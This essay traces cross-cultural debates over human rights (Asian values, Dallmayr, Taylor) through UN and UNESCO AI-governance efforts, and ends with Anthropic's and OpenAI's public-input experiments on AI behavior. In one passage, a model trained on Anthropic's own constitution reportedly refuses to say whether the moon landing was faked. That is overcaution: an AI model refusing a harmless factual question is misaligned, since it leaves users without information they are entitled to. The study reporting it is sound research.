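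The text of the Universal Declaration does not fully support Parekh's complaint. The drafters asked "every individual and every organ of society" to promote the rights in the preamble, and wrote in Article 29 that everyone has duties to the community. They also included rights to work, social security and education, for which Latin American and communist delegates had pressed. Many liberals of the time regarded these as policy aims rather than rights. Parekh's complaint is stronger if it is about the language of rights, since people can protect a young wife without saying that she has a right to protection.

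### The Bangkok Declaration and the uses of "Asian values"

Asian governments reopened the question in the spring of 1993, when they met in Bangkok to prepare for a UN conference on human rights in Vienna. Several of these countries, such as Indonesia and Malaysia, had been under colonial rule or fighting it in 1948. In the Bangkok Declaration, the governments reaffirmed the principles of the Universal Declaration and called human rights "universal in nature", but added that people must bear in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". They also stressed sovereignty and the right to development, and objected to making aid conditional on human rights.

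The phrase "Asian values" does not appear in that document. Politicians popularized the phrase, above all Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia, who said that Asians put family and community before the individual and prefer order to unlimited liberty. *"Asian Values" and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li, 2004) cites Singapore's ambassador to the UN, who held that a distinct set of values justified "exceptional" treatment of rights by Asian governments.

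Many Asians disagreed. Just before the governments met in Bangkok, more than a hundred non-governmental organizations from the region had gathered there and adopted their own declaration. They held that defending human rights abroad does not violate anyone's sovereignty, and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that deny women's rights. In Vienna, the world's governments agreed on a compromise that both Lee and his critics could quote. Under it, regional particularities mattered, but states had to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems".

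Governments also used the idea for purposes that had little to do with values. According to the Carnegie Council's *Authoritarian Culture and the Struggle for Human Rights in Thailand* (1995), Thailand never openly joined China, Malaysia and Singapore in promoting an "Asian Way of Human Rights", but it borrowed the idea to justify "constructive engagement" with the dictatorship in neighbouring Myanmar.

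Parekh separated the political uses of the Asian values argument from its philosophical claim. The governments of China and Vietnam had rejected the concern with rights as "bourgeois, western" and incompatible with their traditions. Kolodziejczyk reports that Parekh interpreted this as a cover for communist rule. The word "bourgeois" supports his interpretation, because the two governments had taken it from Marx, a German, rather than from Confucian tradition. But Parekh's pluralist universalism allows societies to rank shared values differently, so he could not dismiss the philosophical claim just because dictators used it.

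Singapore has examples of both cultural difference and political repression. A 1995 law lets elderly parents who cannot support themselves claim maintenance from their adult children. Many Western liberals would find that strange, but it expresses a view of what families owe each other, and Singaporeans can argue about it. The same state held Chia Thye Poh, an opposition politician, for 23 years without trial, which no Confucian teaching about families explains. By jailing its critics, a government also loses the best evidence about whether its people prefer order to liberty.

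The economist Amartya Sen raised a further objection in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He began with Thomas Paine's complaint in 1776 that Asia had "long expelled" freedom. Lee's generalization was therefore an old Western one with the praise and blame reversed. Sen thought Asia was far too varied for it. Even Confucius, supposedly an advocate of obedience, advised a minister to tell his prince the truth though it might offend him. *"Asian Values" and Human Rights*, a review in Dissent, reports that Asian democrats and activists had debunked the idea of values common to the whole continent, and that the financial crisis of the late 1990s had discredited the "Asian way" of combining capitalism with autocracy. The crisis counts against the claim that authoritarian rule brings growth, but it has no bearing on whether a person's duties to her parents should sometimes outweigh her own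 plans.

### Dallmayr on rights as a promise

In *"Asian values" and global human rights*, published in *Philosophy East and West*, Dallmayr (2002) tried to separate the philosophical question from the dispute between the politicians and their Western critics. He began by distinguishing a message from its messengers. The Christian gospel may be good news even though Spanish soldiers helped to spread it, and human rights may be sound even though powerful Western governments preach them selectively. He also warned critics of the West that relativism was "a bad bargain", because it would leave them no grounds for calling Western domination wrong.

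Dallmayr then criticized two Western ways of defending rights. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive them from action. He argued that anyone who acts has purposes and needs freedom and well-being to pursue them. She must therefore claim a right to both, and she contradicts herself if she denies the same right to other agents. Dallmayr doubted that consistency can produce an obligation, since two people may each need freedom to act without owing each other anything. He also objected that rights are claims on other people, so their basis must lie in how people live together rather than in a single agent. This second objection is less fair to Gewirth, because the last step of his argument does concern other agents.

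Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, gave up the search for foundations. He thought that the West's "human rights culture" was morally superior, but that no fact about human nature could prove it. Dallmayr saw that neither Gewirth nor Rorty had a reason to listen to a Confucian, though they disagreed about much else. Gewirth thought he already knew what every agent must accept, while Rorty wanted to strengthen his own culture and did not expect another culture to change it. Dallmayr wanted universality to move "from a premise to a promise" that people would fulfil by learning from each other, as he later argued in *Beyond Monologue*.

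Westerners might learn from Confucian ethics, which concerned what people in particular roles do for each other. Henry Rosemont, who studied Chinese philosophy, pointed out that classical Chinese had no words for "freedom", "autonomy", "duty" or "rights", although Confucius obviously had an ethics. In the *Analects*, a son whose father has stolen a sheep covers up for him because he is his son, and the father has no right that he could waive. Confucians should also learn from the West. The Confucian scholar Tu Weiming thought that Confucian ideals of character might "be realized more fully in the liberal-democratic society" than under an emperor or a modern authoritarian government. If Tu was right, Lee Kuan Yew was defending Confucian values with the wrong kind of state. Tu also hoped Americans would see how excessive individualism and constant litigation had damaged their own culture of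 rights.

Dallmayr proposed to judge a claim of right by asking who makes it against whom. Rights should protect the weak from the powerful, but the powerful can also use them against the weak. The rights that English barons won from their king could become privileges over their serfs, and today a mining company may use its property rights against the people who live on the land. He therefore wanted more attention to social and economic rights, and to the collective rights of indigenous peoples. He thought these were hard to reconcile with individual rights, since paying for housing or health care usually means limiting someone's property rights.

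This question is useful, but people who disagree about justice will often disagree about the answer. The answer also does not always favour collective rights. In Chia's case, the weak party was a prisoner who needed the individual right to a trial.

Dallmayr sharply criticized Donnelly for writing that traditional ideas of social order do not "absolve Asian governments" from respecting internationally recognized rights. To Dallmayr, this sounded like an emissary who expects only the Chinese to learn. Donnelly's statement does sound that way as a reply to philosophers, but it seems correct as a reply to governments that had reaffirmed the Universal Declaration in Bangkok, and Dallmayr gave no reason to excuse them. He quoted with approval the Malaysian scholar Chandra Muzaffar, who wanted no one to use religious values as "a camouflage for authoritarian elites".

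### Taylor's unforced consensus

Dallmayr ended with a proposal that Charles Taylor had presented at a workshop in Bangkok in March 1996. Taylor hoped for an unforced consensus, in which groups agree on norms of conduct while each justifies them on its own grounds. He took the idea from Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus, and noted that Maritain had already expressed it. Taylor went further than Rawls by asking whether the shared norms had to be expressed in the language of rights.

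Taylor compared two sentences to explain what is special about the language of rights. "It is wrong to kill me" describes a law that applies to everybody. "I have a right to life" makes my protection something like my property. I have a part in enforcing it, and I can in principle give it up, which is why Locke had to call some rights "inalienable". Seventeenth-century European philosophers built a picture of society on such rights, in which individuals exist first and then consent to be governed.

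Critics like Lee attacked the legal forms and the philosophy as one package, but Taylor thought the two could be separated. A country might adopt charters and courts without the individualism, or share much of the Western view of the person but protect people by other means. He suspected that both parts would need changes. Donnelly and the Japanese jurist Onuma Yasuaki disagreed even about what to call the shared value. Donnelly proposed "human dignity", but Onuma answered that dignity came from the same Western philosophy as rights, and he preferred the pursuit of "spiritual as well as material well-being". Taylor did not think they had to settle this, because people can agree on norms without sharing an account of the values beneath them.

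His main example came from Thailand, where the monk Buddhadasa had inspired a reform movement. Some of its lay members, including the activist Sulak Sivaraksa, campaigned for democracy and human rights on Buddhist grounds. They started from the teaching that each person must reach enlightenment by her own effort, and added the duty of non-violence, which they took to forbid all but the most necessary coercion. It follows that a government should not silence or torture people. Western liberals base the same norms on the dignity of free individuals, but a Buddhist can accept them while denying, as Buddhists traditionally do, that there is a permanent self to have such dignity. Fleming's *The Purification of the Mind and the Encounter with Those who Suffer* discusses another Thai monk, Prayudh Payutto, who regarded human rights as a useful human convention that people should eventually outgrow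 as their minds develop.

Taylor also used Thailand to imagine different legal forms. The Thai king had great moral prestige, and in May 1992 he had intervened on television to end a bloody confrontation between the army and protesters. Taylor suggested that a monarch might protect people where other countries rely on judges. The king's endorsement of a military coup in 2006 weakened this suggestion. Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to fifteen years in prison, also makes the king a poor substitute for a court, because nobody may criticize him. Prosecutors had already charged Sulak under that law.

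The Buddhist half of the example has a weakness too. The political scientist McCargo (2004) argues that Thailand democratized despite Buddhism rather than because of it. The reformers were a minority, and the official monastic hierarchy usually supported the state. The reformers' reasoning shows that a Buddhist can find good grounds for human rights, but not that most Thai Buddhists had done so. Barnhart's *An Overlapping Consensus* (2004) credits Taylor with distinguishing a tradition from what Rawls called a comprehensive doctrine. A doctrine is a settled set of beliefs that either supports a norm or does not, whereas a tradition contains rival interpretations. The reformers could therefore argue within Buddhism for a norm that the hierarchy neglected.

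### Agreement without mutual revision

A Thai reformer and a Canadian lawyer can agree to ban torture without changing any of their beliefs. Parekh and Dallmayr wanted a dialogue that could also change how participants saw their own traditions. The reformer might ask why the lawyer's concern for suffering so often doesn't extend beyond human beings, and the lawyer might ask why the Thai monastic authorities forbid the ordination of women. Either could come to see their own tradition differently, and they might agree on norms that neither had held before.

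Taylor's approach has the advantage of requiring less of people. A scholar who believes that his scripture is God's final word can join an unforced consensus because he doesn't have to treat another faith as possibly true. The approach can also produce agreement quickly. The drafters of the 1948 declaration took less than two years, and they would have needed far longer to agree on whether God or nature endows people with reason.

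The disadvantage of agreeing on a norm but not on the reasons for it appears when a new case comes up. Suppose both sides have agreed on a norm against killing, and a dying woman asks her doctor to help her end her life. If the norm rests on her right to life, perhaps she can waive it, but if it rests on the doctor's duty of non-violence, her consent may not release him. The two sides agreed because neither challenged the other's reasons, and they now need those reasons to decide what the norm forbids. In 1948 this problem arose over Article 18, where "freedom of religion" was easy to accept until delegates asked whether it covered leaving Islam. Ignatieff thinks that later attempts to combine Islamic and Western ideas of rights avoided such questions by trading away what mattered to each side, and that the result was "bland and unconvincing".

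An unforced consensus is also hardest to reach where people inside a tradition most need it. If a community's leaders find no grounds for equality between the sexes, there is no agreement on it. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports Taylor's advice that campaigners should not present such a norm as a radical break with the past, because this could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. The advice is sensible as a tactic, and reformers like Sulak followed a similar approach. But it means that reform moves only as fast as conservatives will tolerate, and women are harmed by the delay. At the same workshop, Donald Emmerson pointed out that Taylor's proposal assumed a liberal democratic setting. Citizens of an authoritarian state can hardly reach an unforced consensus if the police arrest people who disagree with it.

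Taylor hoped that people would agree on norms first and then move towards a fusion of horizons, because he expected those who found each other's reasons baffling to start suspecting each other's sincerity. He differed from Dallmayr mainly about the order, since Dallmayr expected understanding to come before any agreement worth having. Taylor's order is better for prisoners, because a ban on torture does not have to wait until people understand each other's reasons for it. The risk is that governments will have little incentive to continue the dialogue once they have signed.

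## Dialogue between states, from the United Nations Year of 2001 to AI governance

Fifty years after the Universal Declaration, governments began to promote dialogue between cultures as a goal in itself. The United Nations made 2001 its Year of Dialogue among Civilizations, which ended with a list of suggested activities. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO negotiated and agreed on a set of principles for the ethics of AI. In July 2026 the UN opened a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has so far decided when to meet next and little else.

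### Khatami's proposal and the Global Agenda

Mohammad Khatami, a reformist cleric who had become Iran's president the year before, proposed the Year to the General Assembly in September 1998. He was answering the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations. During the same visit to New York, Khatami's foreign minister assured Britain that the Iranian government would not threaten Salman Rushdie's life, and the two countries agreed to exchange ambassadors again. Clerics in Iran replied that Khomeini's fatwa still stood, since the minister could make a promise for his government but not for everyone who held power in Iran, let alone for Islam.

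The UN General Assembly concluded the Year on 9 November 2001, eight weeks after the attacks of 11 September, by adopting the *Global Agenda for Dialogue among Civilizations* (2001) without a vote. Article 1 describes dialogue as a process "between and within civilizations" that rests on a collective desire to "uncover and examine assumptions", an idea close to Gadamer's. But Article 3 calls for a collective commitment to human rights, including the equal rights of men and women, so a village elder who doubts that equality will find the question already decided. The Assembly, like Parekh, thus fixed some norms before the dialogue began. The commitment to equal rights is defensible, because without it women might have no place in the dialogue.

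The resolution requires very little of states. Governments "shall promote" dialogue, but the Programme of Action only invites them to consider certain activities "within existing resources", so a government could ignore all of them without breaching the resolution. The activities include cultural festivals, sports competitions, tourism, translations of important books and school courses on other cultures.

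According to the United Nations' *Assembly Proclaims Agenda for Dialogue Among Civilizations* (2001), Bangladesh's representative warned that adopting the text must not be "an end in itself". Guatemala's foreign minister, Gabriel Orellana Rojas, thought the concept of a dialogue among civilizations could lead to misunderstandings, and he described a more modest kind. In 1995, during talks to end its civil war, Guatemala had signed an agreement on the identity and rights of indigenous peoples, with joint commissions of officials and indigenous organizations to follow it up. Voters rejected the related constitutional changes in a 1999 referendum, so this dialogue also had limited success, but it gave Maya organizations specific promises to hold the government to.

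The Global Agenda gave minorities nothing comparable. Iran, Iraq and Turkey all sponsored it, and each had a large Kurdish population with no seat in the Assembly. Khatami's claim to speak for Iran was also uncertain. Iranians had elected him by a wide margin, but Iranian courts closed dozens of newspapers that supported him while he promoted dialogue abroad. Finland's foreign minister rightly told the Assembly that governments were responsible for making the dialogue inclusive, but some of those governments had the most to lose from an inclusive dialogue.

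The Year's effects are hard to find. In March 2001 the Taliban blew up the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan despite appeals from UNESCO and from Muslim governments and clerics. Ten months later President George W. Bush placed Iran in an "axis of evil". Supporters of the Year could fairly answer that translations and school courses change attitudes over decades, and that no resolution could have prevented either event. However, the Agenda set no goal specific enough to show whether it had worked. According to the United Nations, by October 2005 the Assembly was discussing the Agenda in a joint debate with the UN's decade for a culture of peace. Spain and Turkey sponsored a successor that year, the Alliance of Civilizations, which has mostly run forums and youth programmes. The Agenda's only provision for the private sector was an invitation to contribute money.

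### The World Public Forum and its patron

Private groups also took up Khatami's idea. One of the most prominent, the World Public Forum – Dialogue of Civilizations, met every year on the Greek island of Rhodes from 2003. Dallmayr, its executive co-chair, had counted such organizations among his examples of ethical dialogue in his Cairo talk.

Three businessmen founded the Forum: Jagdish Kapur from India, Nicholas Papanicolaou from the United States and Vladimir Yakunin from Russia. Barth's Notes' *"Cultural Liberalization and Decadence" Opposed at Rhodes Conference Organised by Putin Confidant* (2012) traces the initiative to two Russian organizations, the Center of the National Glory of Russia and a foundation named after Saint Andrew. Yakunin, the Forum's best-known patron, held a state post for most of its existence, running the state-owned Russian Railways from 2005 to 2015. The United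 States sanctioned him after Russia moved to annex Crimea. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Officials, Members Of The Russian Leadership's Inner Circle* (2014) cites his official position as the ground and also describes him as a close confidant of Vladimir Putin.

In 2016 the Forum's organizers opened the Dialogue of Civilizations Research Institute in Berlin. Knight (2016), in *Putin associate opens think tank in Berlin*, wrote that Yakunin had founded and financed it, and cited a report in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that he would invest 25 million euros over five years. The newspaper also called the institute an "instrument of Moscow's hybrid warfare". The institute denied taking government money, and its co-founder Peter Schulze said it would not represent Russian interests. DW's *The world, as seen by Russia?* (2018) reported that the institute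 was funded by a Swiss foundation whose main donors were Yakunin and another Russian businessman, Ruben Vardanian. The institute's spokeswoman could not or would not say how much either had given, and its annual report listed sums without names.

Critics thought the institute's funding explained its purpose. Olga Shorina, who directed a foundation named after the murdered Russian opposition politician Boris Nemtsov, said in ThinkProgress' *Why are these American academics helping a sanctioned Russian oligarch* that the institute's main goal was to promote the Kremlin's agenda. The Daily Beast's *Clinton official James Rubin pulls out* reported that James Rubin, a former Clinton administration official, withdrew from the Rhodes Forum. But Stefan Meister, a Russia expert at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told DW that he saw no pro-Kremlin line in the institute's publications and thought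 it had little influence.

Shorina and Meister could both be right. A patron can benefit from associating with respected scholars without dictating what they write, and he has more control over the event than over the papers. After the 2014 Forum, its presidency accused a "global financial oligarchy" of profiting from the world's crises, according to EU Reporter's *Concluding remarks and video footage of the 12th Rhodes Forum*. This was an odd charge from an organization that Yakunin headed. In his opening speech at the next meeting, he warned that consumerism was destroying the cultural values of civilizations, according to the World Public Forum's *Vladimir Yakunin Opens 13th Annual Rhodes Forum* (2015). Scholars at Rhodes could disagree with him, but they did so at an event that he opened and helped to fund.

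Dallmayr defended his own involvement. He told ThinkProgress that Yakunin was only "one man", and that "a complete dialogue obviously has to include a Russian also". The second remark is true, but Yakunin also funded the dialogue, and a funder can decide who is invited to answer him. Dallmayr said that the forum had been turned into a think tank without consulting him, and that he had opposed the change. He was a member of the supervisory board, and if he could not stop it, the invited scholars had little chance. He said he planned to resign, mainly because of age and failing health.

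Another affiliated scholar, Walter Mignolo of Duke University, offered a better defence by noting that rich and powerful people in Germany, France and the United States also fund think tanks. Every convener has interests, so it would be unreasonable to reject a dialogue just because its sponsor has some. Critics can still ask who gave how much, whether anyone but the sponsor can change the agenda, and whether the sponsor's critics are invited. The Berlin institute did badly on the first question and, by Dallmayr's account, on the second. One could ask the same questions of an AI developer that pays for a dialogue about its own behavior principles, though neither Dallmayr nor his critics drew that parallel.

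### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

In November 2019 UNESCO's member states asked for a text on the ethics of AI. The director-general appointed 24 experts from different regions, chaired by the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, and they finished a first version in the spring of 2020. That summer UNESCO held an online survey and regional video meetings, and counted more than 50,000 comments. Government negotiators went through a revised draft in the spring of 2021, and the member states adopted it that November, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The work took two years, about as long as the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

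The process was more open than anything in 1948, but an online survey mostly reaches people who follow UNESCO, and governments made the final decision on every sentence. The most important absentee was the United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The country with most of the leading AI developers therefore took no part in the final negotiations. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

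The Recommendation lists four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy. One of the values is diversity and inclusiveness, under which nobody should use AI to restrict people's "lifestyle choices, beliefs, opinions, expressions or personal experiences". In its chapter on culture, the Recommendation encourages states to use AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages, and to examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect the nuances of human speech. Those effects are a concern for small languages that speakers may soon hear mostly from machines, and companies had little commercial reason to raise the issue.

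Another value may be the best evidence of exchange between traditions. Its name changed from "living in harmony" in the experts' first version to living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" in the final text. In the explanation, every human being belongs to a greater whole, which thrives when all its parts can thrive. This is close to *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that a person is a person through other people, and it has no obvious source in Western liberalism. The new wording has an advantage, whatever the negotiators' reasons for it, because a society where nobody dares to complain is harder to describe as just than as harmonious. Chinese officials had long used the phrase "harmonious society" to justify censorship.

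Elsewhere the governments reached agreement by keeping the wording vague. The text says that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" but defines neither term. China accepted this sentence, and so did Britain, whose intelligence agencies collect communications in bulk. Each could say that its own surveillance did not count. The grounds on which AI must not discriminate include race, gender and religion but not sexual orientation, which some member states protect and others punish. The list ends with "any other grounds", so both groups could accept it. The text also says that "as a rule" humans should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI, which allows exceptions without naming any. Because agreement was voluntary, the governments left these questions to whoever has to apply the text.

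Suppose a developer consulted the Recommendation about the woman in Karachi who asks whether to marry against her parents' wishes. The developer would find support for her freedom to choose, equality between the sexes and respect for cultural diversity, but no guidance on what the system should tell her if her family regards obedience as part of its culture. The Recommendation is more useful on a narrower point. It says people should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates one, which is a rule developers can follow in every country.

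By 2025 several dozen governments had begun or finished UNESCO's readiness assessment, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Chile was one of the first to complete it, and in 2024 revised its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its Congress. Few governments moved that fast. The assessment measures how well a state has prepared, which is weak evidence of how any AI system behaves there.

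The Recommendation does not bind developers. States must submit it to their own authorities and report to UNESCO on what they have done, but face no penalty for doing nothing. In 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Salesforce but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, signed a voluntary agreement with UNESCO to apply it.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, in a resolution that also created a 40-member scientific panel. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, and its two co-chairs summarize each session instead of having delegates negotiate a treaty or declaration. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, including some from companies,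 universities and civil society. It calls the Dialogue the first forum under a General Assembly mandate in which all governments can deliberate on AI governance.

The UN consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop, use and regulate AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. This difference is a reason to doubt that a government's priorities are the same as its people's, although the organizations and individuals who wrote to the UN were not a representative sample of the world's population.

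Delegations also differed over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of them, or of "dignity" or "freedom", in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries. Türkiye and Japan also left out human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The commentary concludes that a human rights approach divides jurisdictions, but the division does not follow cultural lines. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and asked for what the group's statement omitted, and Japan's omission in one short speech does not show that it rejects human rights. A bloc's joint statement usually contains what all its members can accept, so an omission is weak evidence of any one member's values, and weaker evidence of its citizens' values.

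The United States has been the most openly hostile of the major powers. It did not force a vote on the resolution in August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition matters more than most countries' would, because the United States could regulate most of the leading developers by an ordinary act of Congress.

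China supports a larger role for the UN and presents itself as the partner of developing countries. Wang and Chen (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel. He said that countries of the Global South lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards, and that China was helping them through the UN. He also recommended open-source AI, which a country can adapt to its own needs. The gap Song described is real, but China has a commercial interest in this advice because its companies are leading suppliers of the open models those countries might adopt.

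Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) opens by saying that the Dialogue "called for" such a system, but the call came from individual speakers and was not a decision by states. The definite results were the co-chairs' summary, the discussion of the panel's preliminary report and a second session in New York in May 2027. EJIL: Talk! adds that dialogues "are not concurrent monologues", which is close to Dallmayr's complaint about political theory. Two days of prepared statements give delegates little chance to change each other's minds.

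Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, was less hopeful. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when someone asked her that week how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table", she answered that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". She proposed that groups of willing countries and companies adopt safeguards for children now instead of waiting for that agreement, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). That would be faster, but the first countries to act would write the rules that others later have to accept or reject, as Nigeria had to with the Universal Declaration.

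The Dialogue in Geneva placed no new obligations on AI developers. The UN then launched an AI for Good Global Commission, which gave seats to executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE alongside heads of state. Stokel-Walker notes that it has no members from civil society or universities, and that its task is to widen access and build trust rather than to regulate. In the dispute over *The Satanic Verses*, ministers heard mainly from mosque organizations because those were easy to find. The commission's organizers left out the groups most likely to hear from people whom AI has harmed.

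EJIL: Talk! considers universal access to AI the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. That seems right, because governments can agree to share computers and training without agreeing on how the systems should behave. But access alone would bring the same answers to more people. The woman in Karachi might get a free account and still receive advice based on principles that a company wrote in California. Song's proposal goes further, since a Pakistani institution could retrain an open model on its own principles. That institution might consult widely first, but it could also be a government ministry, in which case the advice she received about her marriage would reflect the state's views instead of the company's.

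## How Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted the public on AI behavior

AI developers have asked outsiders how their systems should behave, without waiting for the United Nations to do so. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that a sample of Americans had voted for, and OpenAI paid ten teams to try out democratic methods. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the preferences of about a thousand people in 19 countries. The answers led to changes in a few rules, and both companies kept the final decision.

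### A constitution from a thousand Americans

According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company began its experiment because a small number of developers set the values of AI models and the public had little say. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit research organization. CIP thought Constitutional AI was a promising method to start with because it steers a model directly through written principles, which members of the public can write.

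Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because they relied on a survey company's demographic categories. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

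Participants used Polis, a website that shows people short statements from one another and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

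The researchers chose among these statements by measuring agreement across groups of voters, not just total votes. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose two statements each have the support of about 80 percent of all voters. If 80 percent of each group agrees with the first, it scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If 95 percent of the larger group but only half of the smaller one agrees with the second, it scores 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. A statement needed a score of roughly 0.72 to be included, so even if one group agreed unanimously, almost three-quarters of the other had to agree too. The researchers chose this threshold because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's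 own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since the scoring lets a large minority block a statement. But the scoring protects only the minorities that the software detects. Muslims make up about 1 percent of American adults, so the sample probably included around ten. If all ten had rejected a statement, they would have lowered their group's agreement by two or three percentage points at most, so a rule about how to discuss the Prophet Muhammad could easily have passed over their objections.

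The public constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it mostly described good behavior instead of prohibiting bad behavior. Anthropic had taken some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and had added others about not offending non-Western audiences. For the added principles, the company had to guess what those audiences would find offensive, and a sample made up only of Americans could not correct its guesses.

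The selection rule also excluded statements on which the groups did not agree. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. These are roughly the two sides of the "Asian values" dispute, but here the disagreement was among Americans. Omitting both left the question open, because a user may still ask whether she should give up a job abroad to look after her father. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

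They then trained two versions of a model that differed only in their constitutions. The versions did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The version with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test for social bias. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this version explained the scientific consensus, while the version with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

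On opinion-survey questions, the public version's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans, whether conservative or liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public version declined to give an opinion more often. This makes some sense, since people can want an AI to be impartial without wanting it to share their politics. However, the researchers could not directly measure whether either version followed its principles. Their results are good evidence that the constitution changed the model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the model behaves as the voters intended.

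Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public one. In March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's ten grants

OpenAI's first exercise was based on a more demanding idea of democracy. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in which a broadly representative group would exchange opinions, deliberate and reach a decision by a transparent process. It described deliberation as helping people understand each other's views and reconsider their own, a definition Dallmayr could largely have accepted. One question it suggested to applicants was what principles should guide AI when human rights and local cultures or laws differ, for instance over women's rights, and whether the answers should change with the user's location. But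 OpenAI said the results would not be binding, at least for now.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 grant applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winning teams had members from 12 countries, and OpenAI asked each team to involve at least 500 participants and report within about three months. The repository for OpenAI's *Democratic inputs* includes "Case Law for AI Policy", which held workshops with experts on particular scenarios, and "Deliberation at Scale". Another team gave people tokens to distribute among statements, so they could show both which side they were on and how strongly they felt.

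The most encouraging result came from a team called Collective Dialogues. Its American participants produced guidelines for AI assistants, including on information about vaccines, and every guideline had the support of more than 72 percent each of Democrats, independents and Republicans. However, a few people in each session thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions at all, and the majority outvoted them. They were in the same position as a minority that fails to persuade the majority under Parekh's procedure.

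Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Defenders of dialogue want people to change their minds because of reasons they hear from others, but daily changes suggest that many participants had no settled view. A developer that surveys them once may therefore be recording a passing mood. Participants seemed to see the need for revision, as 85 percent on average supported a clause calling for the chosen policy to be expanded and updated regularly.

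Reaching people outside the usual online panels was harder. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve of its behavior in general. Speech recognition software is supposed to make large discussions affordable, but it worked worst for speakers of the languages that developers hear from least. Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, ran focus groups both online and in person and had trouble transcribing them because the available tools worked poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

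OpenAI's report on the grants described lessons and plans, but no changes to its models. The company used the lessons to set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public views and using them in training. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes to the Model Spec.

### Comparing a thousand people with the Model Spec

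In August 2025 the team published its main study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The study recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their answers in their native language but had to be able to read English.

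OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests that a user might make, on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of judgment. Each request came with four responses written to reflect different opinions, and participants ranked them and explained their ranking. This spared participants from reading the Model Spec, a long technical document, but they could judge only the situations OpenAI had thought to include.

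To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses by those rules. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

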